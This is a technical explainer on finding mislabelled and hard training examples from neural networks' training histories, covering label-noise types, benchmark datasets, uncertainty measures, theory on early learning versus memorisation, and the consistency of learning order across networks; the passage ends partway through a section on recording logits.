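# Using the order in which neural networks learn training examples to find hard and mislabelled data

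## What is recorded during training, and in what sense it measures uncertainty

A neural-network classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "truck", or skin images marked with a diagnosis. Some of the labels are wrong, because people make mistakes when labelling and labels taken from web pages can be inaccurate. A dataset of a million images is too large to check by hand, so one family of methods uses the training run to look for the mistakes. A network learns to predict the given label for some examples on its first pass through the data and for others much later, and it learns a few labels that it later forgets. This history can help identify which labels to recheck, and recording it takes little extra computation because the classifier has to be trained anyway.

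### From an image to a table of numbers

For each image, a classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers, the logits, and its prediction is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the given label, which is the example's label in the dataset, whether right or wrong. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the given label. Here it is 0.42 if the given label is the first class and 2.32 if it is the third. Each training step adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and a run usually takes tens or hundreds of them. Training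 never uses the true class, so if a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", every epoch pushes the network towards predicting "cat" for that picture.

Saving the logits of every example at every epoch produces a table with one row per example and one column per epoch. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) defines training dynamics as this table plus a column of the given labels. For 50,000 images, ten classes and 100 epochs, there are 50 million logits, which take up about 200 megabytes at four bytes each. The four invented rows below show only the probability of the given label, which is "cat" in each.

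| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat in plain view | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A cat half behind a curtain | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| A blur that could be a cat or a dog | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| A dog in plain view | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The half-hidden cat is a hard example, meaning its label is correct but the network fits it late or unsteadily. The dog is a mislabelled example, and by epoch 40 the two are almost indistinguishable.

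### Why the end of training is a poor place to look

Real networks behave like that last column. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and otherwise the same settings, its training accuracy was the same, 100%, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

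The effect did not depend on a special architecture. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels, and a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues did not retune anything for the random labels, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole mixture perfectly at every level of corruption. The exception was AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to converge on random labels once they added a penalty on large weights. The result therefore applies to networks with enough capacity and training time, which today includes most networks.

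A network memorises a label when it fits it using features peculiar to that example, not patterns shared with other examples. Once the network has memorised the wrong labels in its training data, it predicts them with high probability, as it also does the right ones.

Within 40 epochs, a network can learn to reproduce nearly all the wrong labels in its training data. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took an image network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images labelled by human annotators. Of the 5,000 training images they examined, 16.5% had wrong labels. After two epochs, the network's prediction differed from the given label on 17.7% of the images, close to the true share of wrong labels. After 40 epochs, it differed on 0.1%. With artificial errors in 58.4% of the labels, the disagreement fell from 61.0%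 to 1.9%.

In the same results, the network disagreed with 8.8% of the original labels after two epochs on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, although the experiment counts all of those labels as correct. Early disagreement therefore picks up hard examples as well as wrong labels. The finished network's outputs also still carry some information about which labels are wrong. This can be measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the noisiest human labels, the final loss reached an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76, which is better than chance but a weak basis for discarding data. A score that Li, Fan and colleagues computed from the network's gradients reached 0.94 to 0.96.

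The values leading up to the last column are more useful because networks tend to fit patterns that many examples share before they memorise the rest. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*.

### Kinds of wrong label

How well this works depends on how the labels went wrong. The standard way to describe label errors is a table of probabilities T, where Tᵢⱼ(x) is the chance that an image x of true class i is labelled j. Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 100 cats, and 18 of them have wrong labels.

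- Under symmetric noise the errors spread evenly over the other classes, so about two cats become "dog", two become "ship", two become "truck" and so on. Each wrong class has probability ε/(K − 1), where ε is the noise rate.
- Under pair-flip noise all 18 become "dog". Every class has one particular other class into which its errors fall.
- Under instance-dependent noise the 18 are mostly the dark, blurred or half-hidden cats, the ones an annotator could easily get wrong.

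Symmetric and pair-flip noise both choose at random which examples in a class to mislabel, and researchers can produce either with a few lines of code. Pickler and colleagues use them as opposite extremes because symmetric noise spreads a class's wrong labels across all the other classes, while pair-flip noise assigns them all to one. In older work, Zhang and colleagues drew random labels from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the true one, so about a tenth of the labels stayed correct even when every label was randomized.

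Human errors differ from both. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. The workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than they confused other classes, which rules out purely symmetric noise. To test whether errors also depended on how the individual image looked, the researchers divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the error patterns across clusters. As a control, they generated artificial errors with the same average T. The human errors varied from cluster to cluster, while the artificial ones hardly did (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary training lost nine more points of test accuracy to human errors than to artificial errors with the same T. Symmetric noise is an easier test of a detection method than human errors are.

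### The datasets

Most experiments on the subject use a handful of image collections.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Share of wrong labels | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | treated as none | researchers add them |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | treated as none | researchers add them |
| CIFAR-10N | the CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 9.0%, 17–18% or 40.2% | paid annotators |
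| CIFAR-100N | the CIFAR-100 images | 100 | 40.2% | paid annotators |
| Clothing1M | about 1 million | 14 | about 38% (estimate) | web pages |
| Food-101N | about 285,000 | 101 | about 20% (estimate) | web pages |

CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, small enough that people confuse them. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image, and Wei and colleagues built several label sets from their answers. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote (9.0% wrong), each "random" set uses one worker's answer (17% to 18%), and "worst" uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one (40.2%). The dataset is unusually useful because the noise rate changes between label sets while the images stay the same. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image.

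In these datasets, a label counts as wrong if it differs from the official label, but the official label is not always the better one. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, but all three matched the official label on only 59.79%. So on roughly 240 images, three people independently chose the same label and it was counted as wrong. CIFAR-100 also contains photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish" but which annotators tend to label "man". Both labels are true of these images, so a detection method has no single correct answer to find.

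The label errors in Clothing1M and Food-101N arose naturally, but only a subset of the images has verified labels. The noise rates are therefore estimates, and for most of the images nobody can check whether a method has judged the label correctly.

### Ambiguous data and too little data

A network can assign a low probability to a label for different reasons, and the literature usually distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguous data, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the first with a fair coin, whose outcome nobody can predict however much they know about coins. They illustrate the second with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether it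 means head or tail, but can look it up. In image classification, a blurred image that could be a cat or a dog causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a clear photograph of a rare breed with only two examples in the training set causes epistemic uncertainty.

The training history seems to offer both. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, take the probability pₑ of the given label at each epoch e, with average p̄ over the run, and split the total uncertainty like this:

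p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pₑ − p̄)² + average of pₑ(1 − pₑ)

Seedat and colleagues call the first term on the right epistemic, because it measures how far the output moves as the weights change. It is the square of the *variability* (the standard deviation of pₑ over epochs) that *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) used to pick out ambiguous examples. They call the last term aleatoric. If the probability stays at 0.5 throughout training, the variability is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.25, its maximum. If it alternates between 0 and 1 from epoch to epoch, the aleatoric term is zero and the variability is 0.5, its maximum. Seedat and colleagues conclude that variability misses the examples on which the network remains uncertain throughout training, and they are clearly right when the probability stays at 0.5.

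Suppose, though, that a dog is labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability near zero at every epoch. Both terms are then near zero, so by this measure there is hardly any uncertainty about the example, even though its label is wrong. The sign of the wrong label is the low mean confidence, p̄.

There is also reason to doubt that the first term measures a lack of data. A probability that stays at 0 for the first half of training and at 1 for the second half has the same variability as one that alternates between 0 and 1 throughout. The first pattern may come from a clean example that the network learned halfway through training. Swayamdipta and colleagues also acknowledge that the states of one network at different epochs differ less than separately trained networks would. Their evidence is stronger for mean confidence. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs each labelled by several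 annotators, low mean confidence often went with disagreement among the annotators, and variability helped little in predicting that disagreement once mean confidence was taken into account.

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also causes problems outside the study of training histories. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question to two models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by the number of plausible models left would say it is close to its minimum. The paper also cites measurements across many estimation methods in which the values meant to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the two often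 gave nearly the same ranking.

Wrong labels do not fit well into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, counts label noise as aleatoric, and more data from the same careless annotators would not remove it. But a person can correct a wrong label in seconds by looking at the image again.

### Probabilities and rankings

*Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023) describes two ways a score can be good. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Formally, P(correct | c = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where c is the confidence. A score ranks well if predictions with higher scores are more likely to be correct, whatever the exact values. Neither property implies the other. A network that is right 90% of the time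 and reports 0.9 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to rank its predictions. Halving all the scores of a calibrated network makes them miscalibrated but doesn't change the ranking.

Finding wrong labels mostly requires ranking examples by how likely the *given label* is to be wrong. Someone with the budget to recheck 2,000 images needs to know which 2,000 are most suspicious, but does not need a probability for each. Learning time, the epoch at which the network first predicts the given label, can be used for this ranking, although it is an epoch number and not a probability.

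Mean confidence is easier to misread because it lies between 0 and 1 and so looks like the probability that the label is correct. Suppose the network assigns an example's label a probability near 0 for the first ten epochs and near 1 from then on. The mean confidence is about 0.5 if training stops after 20 epochs and about 0.9 if it stops after 100, but the label is equally likely to be correct in both cases. Converting mean confidence into that likelihood requires some examples with verified labels.

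### Calling learning order "uncertainty"

Dong defines the uncertainty of a network as any function determined by the network that assigns a number or a vector to an input, with or without its label. This definition includes the highest softmax probability and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when they spread over many classes. It also includes the order in which the network learned its examples, which Dong lists among the measures based on training dynamics.

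The broad definition is useful mainly because it allows scores that depend on the label. Entropy depends only on the image, which limits its use for finding wrong labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two photographs of harmless moles over the course of training, one correctly labelled but hard and the other labelled "melanoma". Their entropy curves were nearly indistinguishable, and telling them apart required also checking whether the prediction matched the given label. Learning time and mean confidence already include that comparison. The definition also counts both these scores and the classical ones as measures of uncertainty, so researchers can test them all on one task and keep whichever ranks best.

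The definition is broad enough to include a logit from an untrained network, whose weights are still random. It does not require a score to behave like a probability, to grow as the evidence gets weaker, or to separate an ambiguous image from a rare or mislabelled one. Experiments on each dataset have to show whether learning order does any of these things. An example's learning time also depends on the training run. With a smaller learning rate, the same image may have a learning time of 60 instead of 20, so a learning time is meaningful only relative to those of other examples in the same run.

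## Why correctly labelled examples tend to be learned first, and how consistent the order is

A learning time is useful only if it depends on the example more than on chance. Each training run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so a network could learn an image early in one run and late in the next for reasons unrelated to the image or its label. On real photographs and text, however, different networks learn many of the same examples first, and they tend to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones.

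### Some examples are easy for almost every network

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits for one epoch each, giving every network different initial weights and a different order of the data. They then recorded the share of networks that misclassified each of 1,000 digits. If all the digits were equally difficult, these shares would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the average error rate. This is at most five percentage points. The actual shares varied far more, from nearly zero for many digits to nearly 100% for certain others.

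When the researchers replaced the digits with random pixels, the shares varied about as much as chance predicts, so no random image was noticeably harder than another. When they kept the real digits but randomized the labels, the shares varied more than chance predicts, though still much less than in the real data. Perhaps some similar digits happened to get the same label, which would give the networks a few patterns to learn.

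The same researchers measured how strongly each example influenced the rest of training by computing how sensitive the later loss was to small changes in that example's pixels. Only some examples had a large influence when the data were real digits, but nearly all did when the data were random. An ordinary 7 adds little to what a network has already learned from other 7s, whereas each random example has to be fitted separately. Consistent with this explanation, adding examples lengthened training much more when the images were random pixels than when they were real.

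To find out whether networks fit simple patterns before complicated ones, Arpit and colleagues needed a measure of how complicated a network's predictions are. They looked at decision boundaries, the places in the space of possible images where the predicted class changes. If a network carves this space into many small regions, more images lie close to a boundary. An image x is a *critical sample* if there is another image x̂ with a different predicted class and

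|xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ r for every pixel j.

The critical sample ratio is the share of images in a set that are critical samples. To find these, the researchers searched around each image for a change of size r that altered the prediction. They set r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. They used validation images, which the network does not train on, because training keeps moving the boundaries away from the training images even after the network classifies them correctly.

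On CIFAR-10, the critical sample ratio rose gradually over the epochs and then levelled off, and it was higher for networks trained on random images or random labels. When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels. As it went on to fit the random labels, validation accuracy fell and the ratio rose sharply. The network had first learned the patterns that carry over to new images, and it needed much more complicated boundaries to fit the rest.

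### Why the majority wins at first

Each training step adds up small changes to the weights, one from every example in the batch. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the list of class probabilities for example i, yᵢ is a list with 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, and Jᵢ describes how the logits for that example depend on the weights. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so each example pushes the logit of class k up or down in proportion to yₖ − pₖ. The given label appears only in this difference. Two similar images have similar Jᵢ, so they push the same weights, and they push them in the same direction if they have the same label.

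Take 100 pictures of cats in a dataset with two classes, cat and dog, and suppose that 20 of the cats are labelled "dog". All 100 have pointed ears, and an untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.5. Each of the 80 correctly labelled pictures pushes the link between pointed ears and "cat" up by 0.5, and each of the 20 others pushes it down by 0.5. The net push is 40 − 10 = 30, compared with 50 if all the labels were correct. In general, with a noise rate of η, the net pull as a share of the maximum is

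(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η,

which is 0.6 at 20% noise, 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

Suppose one of the mislabelled cats is sitting on a red cushion, and no other picture contains a red cushion. The network could fit this picture's label by linking red cushions to "dog", but only this picture pushes in that direction, with a strength of 0.5. The push on pointed ears is 60 times as large, so the network learns about ears first.

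At first, learning about ears makes the network fit the mislabelled pictures worse. The table tracks the 100 cat pictures as the network raises the probability it assigns them of being "cat", using only the feature they share.

| Probability of "cat" | Push per correct label | Push per wrong label | Net push from all 100 | Loss, correct label | Loss, wrong label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
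| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 15 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

The average loss falls although the loss on the 20 mislabelled cats more than doubles. At a probability of 0.80, the two groups' opposing effects on the shared feature's weight cancel, since 80 × 0.20 = 20 × 0.80, and the shared feature can't reduce the average loss any further. But each mislabelled picture now affects the weights of its own features four times as strongly as each correctly labelled one does. If training continues, the network can lower the loss only by using details such as the red cushion, so it memorises the wrong labels.

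Liu and colleagues proved a version of this even for a linear classifier, trained on examples from two overlapping clouds of points with a random minority mislabelled. Early in training, the classifier gets better at predicting the *true* class of the mislabelled examples. As training continues, correctly labelled examples have less influence on each update and mislabelled ones have more, and with unlimited training the classifier memorises every wrong label. The proof requires the number of dimensions to be large but slightly smaller than the number of examples. With 20% of the labels wrong, for instance, it has to be between 80% and 100% of the number of examples.

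They saw the same sequence in a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong label.

When labels are completely random, the gradients from different examples mostly cancel, so training starts slowly. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained VGG11, an 11-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. With true labels, it began to fit the data at once. With random labels, it went through what they call a hunting stage, with small gradients and little progress, and then fitted the data quickly. They attribute this later speed-up to the network learning to represent dissimilar images with the same label in similar ways, after which the gradients agree. However, they measured gradients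 with respect to the pixels, which are only an indirect guide to gradients with respect to the weights.

### More than two classes

With K classes, the wrong labels no longer all push in the same direction. For a group of images that look alike, the average push on the logit of class k is

sₖ − pₖ,

where sₖ is the share of the group labelled k and pₖ is the probability the network currently gives to k. An untrained network gives each class about 1/K, so at first it raises the probability of every label that more than 1/K of the group carries, and it raises the most common label fastest. The pushes stop balancing out to a net change once the probabilities match the shares.

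Under symmetric noise the true label has a share of 1 − η and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The true label is therefore the most common one when

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K.

With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong labels, the correct label is still the most common at any noise rate below 90%. At 60% noise, 40% of the cats are still labelled "cat" and only 6.7% have any particular wrong label. *LiLAW* (2025), a paper on reweighting noisy training data, also notes that the correct label can be the most common in a class where more than half of the labels are wrong, provided the mistakes are spread out.

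Under pair-flip noise, all the mislabelled examples from a given class get the same wrong label, so the condition is 1 − η > η, or η < 1/2, regardless of the number of classes. The next table shows the effect for ten classes when the network's probabilities match the label shares but it has not memorised any examples. Before training, the loss is about 2.30 for every example.

| Noise | Share with the true label | Share with the most common wrong label | Loss, correct label | Loss, wrong label |
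|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 0.22 | 3.81 |
| Symmetric, 60% | 40% | 6.7% | 0.92 | 2.71 |
| Pair-flip, 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Pair-flip, 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Under symmetric noise, the loss on mislabelled examples rises above its starting value, as it did with two classes. Under pair-flip noise it falls, because the network learns that many cat pictures are labelled "dog". At 40% pair-flip noise the mislabelled examples still have the higher loss, but the gap is much smaller than at 60% symmetric noise. At 60% pair-flip noise the correctly labelled examples have the higher loss, so a method that treats high-loss examples as suspicious would flag them instead of the mislabelled ones.

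Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) proved the general version in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. They consider the network that minimises average cross-entropy over unlimited noisy data. For an image of true class i, this network gives each class j a probability of exactly Tᵢⱼ, the share of class i images labelled j in the noise table. It therefore predicts the true class of every image if and only if, for every class i, Tᵢᵢ is larger than every other entry in row i.

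Ranking examples by loss requires a further condition. Among images labelled "dog", real dogs have a lower loss than mislabelled cats only if dogs get the label "dog" more often than cats do. When this holds for every pair of classes, each correctly labelled example has a lower loss than every mislabelled example with the same given label. The theorem does not guarantee that losses are comparable between images labelled "dog" and images labelled "truck".

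A trained network only approximates this ideal one. The ranking still holds if every predicted probability is within half the difference between the two relevant shares. This allows an error of (0.80 − 0.022)/2, or about 0.39, for 20% symmetric noise with ten classes, but only 0.10 for 40% pair-flip noise. So detection can become unreliable well before pair-flip noise reaches 50%.

In Gui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, some mislabelled examples had a lower loss than correctly labelled ones when the pair-flip rate was 50% or 60%. They also trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a noisy training set. With more data, the gap in loss between correctly labelled and mislabelled examples widened, and the low-loss examples contained fewer errors. This fits the mechanism, because each added example that shares a pattern strengthens the push towards the majority label,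 while the push towards one example's peculiar features stays the same.

All these calculations assume that labelling errors depend only on the true class. Human errors also depend on the image, so the true label can be the most common one among cats as a whole but not among dark, blurred cats. If most of the dark, blurred cats are labelled "dog", the network learns that wrong label early because it is the majority label for those images.

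### A two-stage theorem from 2025

A later proof follows a non-linear network through the whole of training. Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, study artificial data with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has two parts:

x = [yμ, ξ],

in either order. The signal μ is the same for the whole dataset apart from its sign, like pointed ears that all cats share. The noise ξ is a list of d random numbers drawn separately for each example and unrelated to its class, like the cushion. Each label then flips with a fixed probability below one half, which may differ between the classes.

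The network is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to both parts of an example. Training changes only the first layer, using the whole dataset at every step. The proof splits what each filter has learned into a signal coefficient γ and a separate coefficient ρᵢ for the noise of each example i. At every step the change in γ is proportional to

(Σ gᵢ over correctly labelled examples − Σ gᵢ over mislabelled examples) · ‖μ‖²,

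where the sums include the examples whose signal activates the filter. The push gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the network fits the given label of example i. This is the majority pull again. The coefficient ρᵢ receives a push only from example i, always towards its given label.

Averaged over the filters, the margin of an example, its logit for the given label minus its logit for the other class, is approximately

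- γ + ρᵢ if the label is correct
- ρᵢ − γ if the label is wrong.

The signal makes a correct label easier for the network to fit and a wrong one harder. While γ is larger than ρᵢ, the network predicts the true class of a mislabelled example.

In the first stage, γ outgrows every ρᵢ. By the theorem, there is a training step T₁ at which the network predicts the given label of every correctly labelled example and the true class of every mislabelled one. A loss threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss at a margin of zero, therefore separates the two groups perfectly at that step. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero. The network still fits all the correct labels, but ρᵢ has overtaken γ for mislabelled examples that make up a fixed fraction of the dataset, and the network now predicts their wrong labels. Its error rate on test data is then at least half the smaller of the two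 flipping probabilities. This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which the examples reuse noise from the training examples with some fresh noise added.

The theorem requires several conditions. The most informative concerns the quantity

n‖μ‖²/(σ²d),

where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of each random number in ξ. Up to a constant factor, this compares the combined push of all n examples on the signal with the push of a single example on its own noise. It has to stay within constant bounds as the dataset grows. If it is too small, the proof can no longer show that the network learns the signal before it memorises. The network must also start from small weights and use a small learning rate.

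Another condition, that the dimension d be larger than n² by some further factor, is far from ordinary practice. A dataset of 50,000 examples would need more than 2.5 billion numbers per example, and a CIFAR image has 3,072. Han and colleagues still observed the two stages outside this range. In an artificial dataset with n = 100, d = 2,000 and a tenth of the labels wrong, accuracy on the wrong labels fell to zero before rising again. They also trained a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the wrong labels again dropped at first and later reached 100%. A tool that highlights the pixels behind a prediction marked wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered parts of the background at epochs 81 and 121.

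The proof doesn't cover deeper networks or labelling errors that depend on the image. A more serious limitation for finding wrong labels is that it assumes every example contains the same signal at the same strength, so the perfect separation at T₁ is only between wrong labels and *easy* correct ones. A correctly labelled example with a weak signal, such as a photo of a half-hidden cat, could also have a high loss at T₁. Nobody can calculate T₁ for a real dataset, so the researchers suggest using the epoch with the highest validation accuracy instead.

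### Do different networks learn examples in the same order?

The mechanism predicts that common patterns come first, but it doesn't say how closely two networks will agree about particular images. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested this by training N networks with the same architecture and different random starts. For an example x with label y, their agreement score at epoch e is the share of networks that predict the label:

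Aₑ(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ,ₑ(x) = y],

where fᵢ,ₑ(x) is the prediction of network i after e epochs and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *accessibility* of an example is the average of this score over a set E of epochs:

accessibility(x, y) = (1/|E|) Σₑ Aₑ(x, y).

If no network classifies an image correctly at epochs 1 and 5, but all of them do at epochs 30 and 100, the image's accessibility over those four epochs is 0.5. Images that the networks learn earlier have higher accessibility.

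The distribution of agreement scores shows whether the networks learn independently. Suppose each of 27 networks is 50% accurate. If they got different images right at random, most images would score near 0.5. If they all got the same images right, half the images would score 1 and the other half 0.

Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet and found something close to the second pattern. After a few epochs the scores formed two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. As accuracy improved, images moved from the lower peak to the upper one, with relatively few in between at any time. When the networks misclassified an image, they also tended to give the same wrong answer. The two peaks appeared on both training and validation images, and again on several other image collections and about 39,000 programming questions labelled by programming language.

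Networks trained on different images still learned the same test images in almost the same order. The researchers divided Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, into 60 parts of 1,000 images, trained a separate group of 100 networks on each part, and compared the order in which the groups learned the test images.

The order was also similar across networks with different architectures. The table gives the correlation between accessibility scores from different groups of models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It also includes AdaBoost, an older method that improves by adding simple classifiers one at a time and was not a neural network in this experiment.

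| Models compared | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| VGG19 and a smaller VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| VGG19 and a smaller VGG | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |
| Smaller VGG and AdaBoost on pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| Smaller VGG and AdaBoost on features from a trained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

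The correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high, given that AlexNet's final error rate on ImageNet was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. The low figures for AdaBoost suggest that the order depends on how neural networks learn as well as on the data, since typical images would otherwise come first for any method.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, found clearer limits to the agreement between architectures. They recorded when 142 combinations of architecture and training method learned each CIFAR-10 image. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, agreed well with one another, especially when they were closely related. They agreed much less with fully connected networks, which have no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours. Showing the hardest images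 first also changed the order. The order is therefore similar within a family of networks under ordinary training, but it may not carry over to a very different model.

### When the common order disappears

Hacohen and colleagues also looked for data that networks would not learn in a common order, and found three cases. One was a set of artificial images of striped patches in 12 classes, which differed in colour and in the angle of the stripes. Another consisted of points from two heavily overlapping clouds in 3,072 dimensions, where the networks seemed to learn independently of one another. In both of these cases the networks could learn the task, so training a neural network does not by itself produce a common order.

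The third case is the most relevant to wrong labels. The researchers took 2,500 CIFAR-100 photographs of small mammals and shuffled the labels. Training accuracy still reached 100%, but the two peaks vanished. They measured this with

kurtosis − skewness² − 1,

which is 0 when every score takes one of two values and 2 for a bell curve. With the true labels, the same type of network stayed at or below 0.22 during training. With shuffled labels, the value on the training images never fell below 1.07. Each network memorised the images in its own order.

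Gu and Tresp reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They generated images that one trained network strongly assigned to a class and checked whether other networks classified them the same way. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, even with different architectures, but those trained on random labels did not, even when only the random initialisation differed. Gu and Tresp summarise this as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". When only some labels were random, the networks became less alike as the noise rate increased.

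This suggests that if a minority of the labels in a dataset are wrong, networks will learn the mislabelled examples late in most runs, because the patterns those examples share with others favour the correct labels. The order in which the mislabelled examples are learned will change from run to run. Shuffled labels are an extreme case, though. Someone who labels a wolf as a dog has not chosen the label at random, and different networks may well learn it at a similar point in training.

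### A single run is less reliable

The correlation of 0.99 between groups of ResNet-50 networks is between averages over 13 networks in each group, and averaging removes much of the randomness. Anyone who uses a single training run to look for wrong labels gets noisier scores. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared many ways of scoring how difficult examples are, across repeated runs and different architectures. The scores were noisy in individual runs but strongly correlated with a single underlying notion of difficulty. Some examples' scores were also much more sensitive than others to the choice of architecture.

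More recent evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in three training runs with different random starts. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped over a short period, then levelled off. This drop came at a similar time in all three runs.

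They tested the order more precisely on a synthetic arithmetic task, where longer expressions are harder. They trained one model on equal numbers of expressions of each length and another on mostly short ones. Both models learned 5,955 of the 10,000 test expressions during the period the researchers could observe. For each of these, the researchers counted how many of the others each model had learned earlier. The two models' counts had a correlation of 0.87.

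The agreement was weaker among expressions that the models learned late. Wang and colleagues therefore treat learning time as a rough guide to the order, and they group examples into broad bins before using it. The same caution applies when searching for wrong labels, because most mislabelled examples are also learned late. If a network learns one image at epoch 60 and another at epoch 63, a second run could easily reverse their order.

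## Recording the training history and turning it into a score

Recording a training history takes only a few extra lines of code, but the ranking depends on which of the network's outputs are saved, when they are saved, for which version of each image and over how many runs.

### What to save

Training programs usually shuffle the examples every epoch, so each example first needs a permanent number. The most complete record is then every logit at every epoch. At four bytes per number, N examples, K classes and E epochs take up

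4 × N × K × E bytes.

A smaller record stores two numbers for each example at each epoch: the probability of the given label and the margin, which is the logit for the given label minus the largest other logit. The margin is positive when the network predicts the given label and negative when it predicts another class. This record takes 8 × N × E bytes, however many classes there are.

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Epochs | All logits | Two numbers |
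|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 200 | 400 MB | 80 MB |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 200 | 4 GB | 80 MB |
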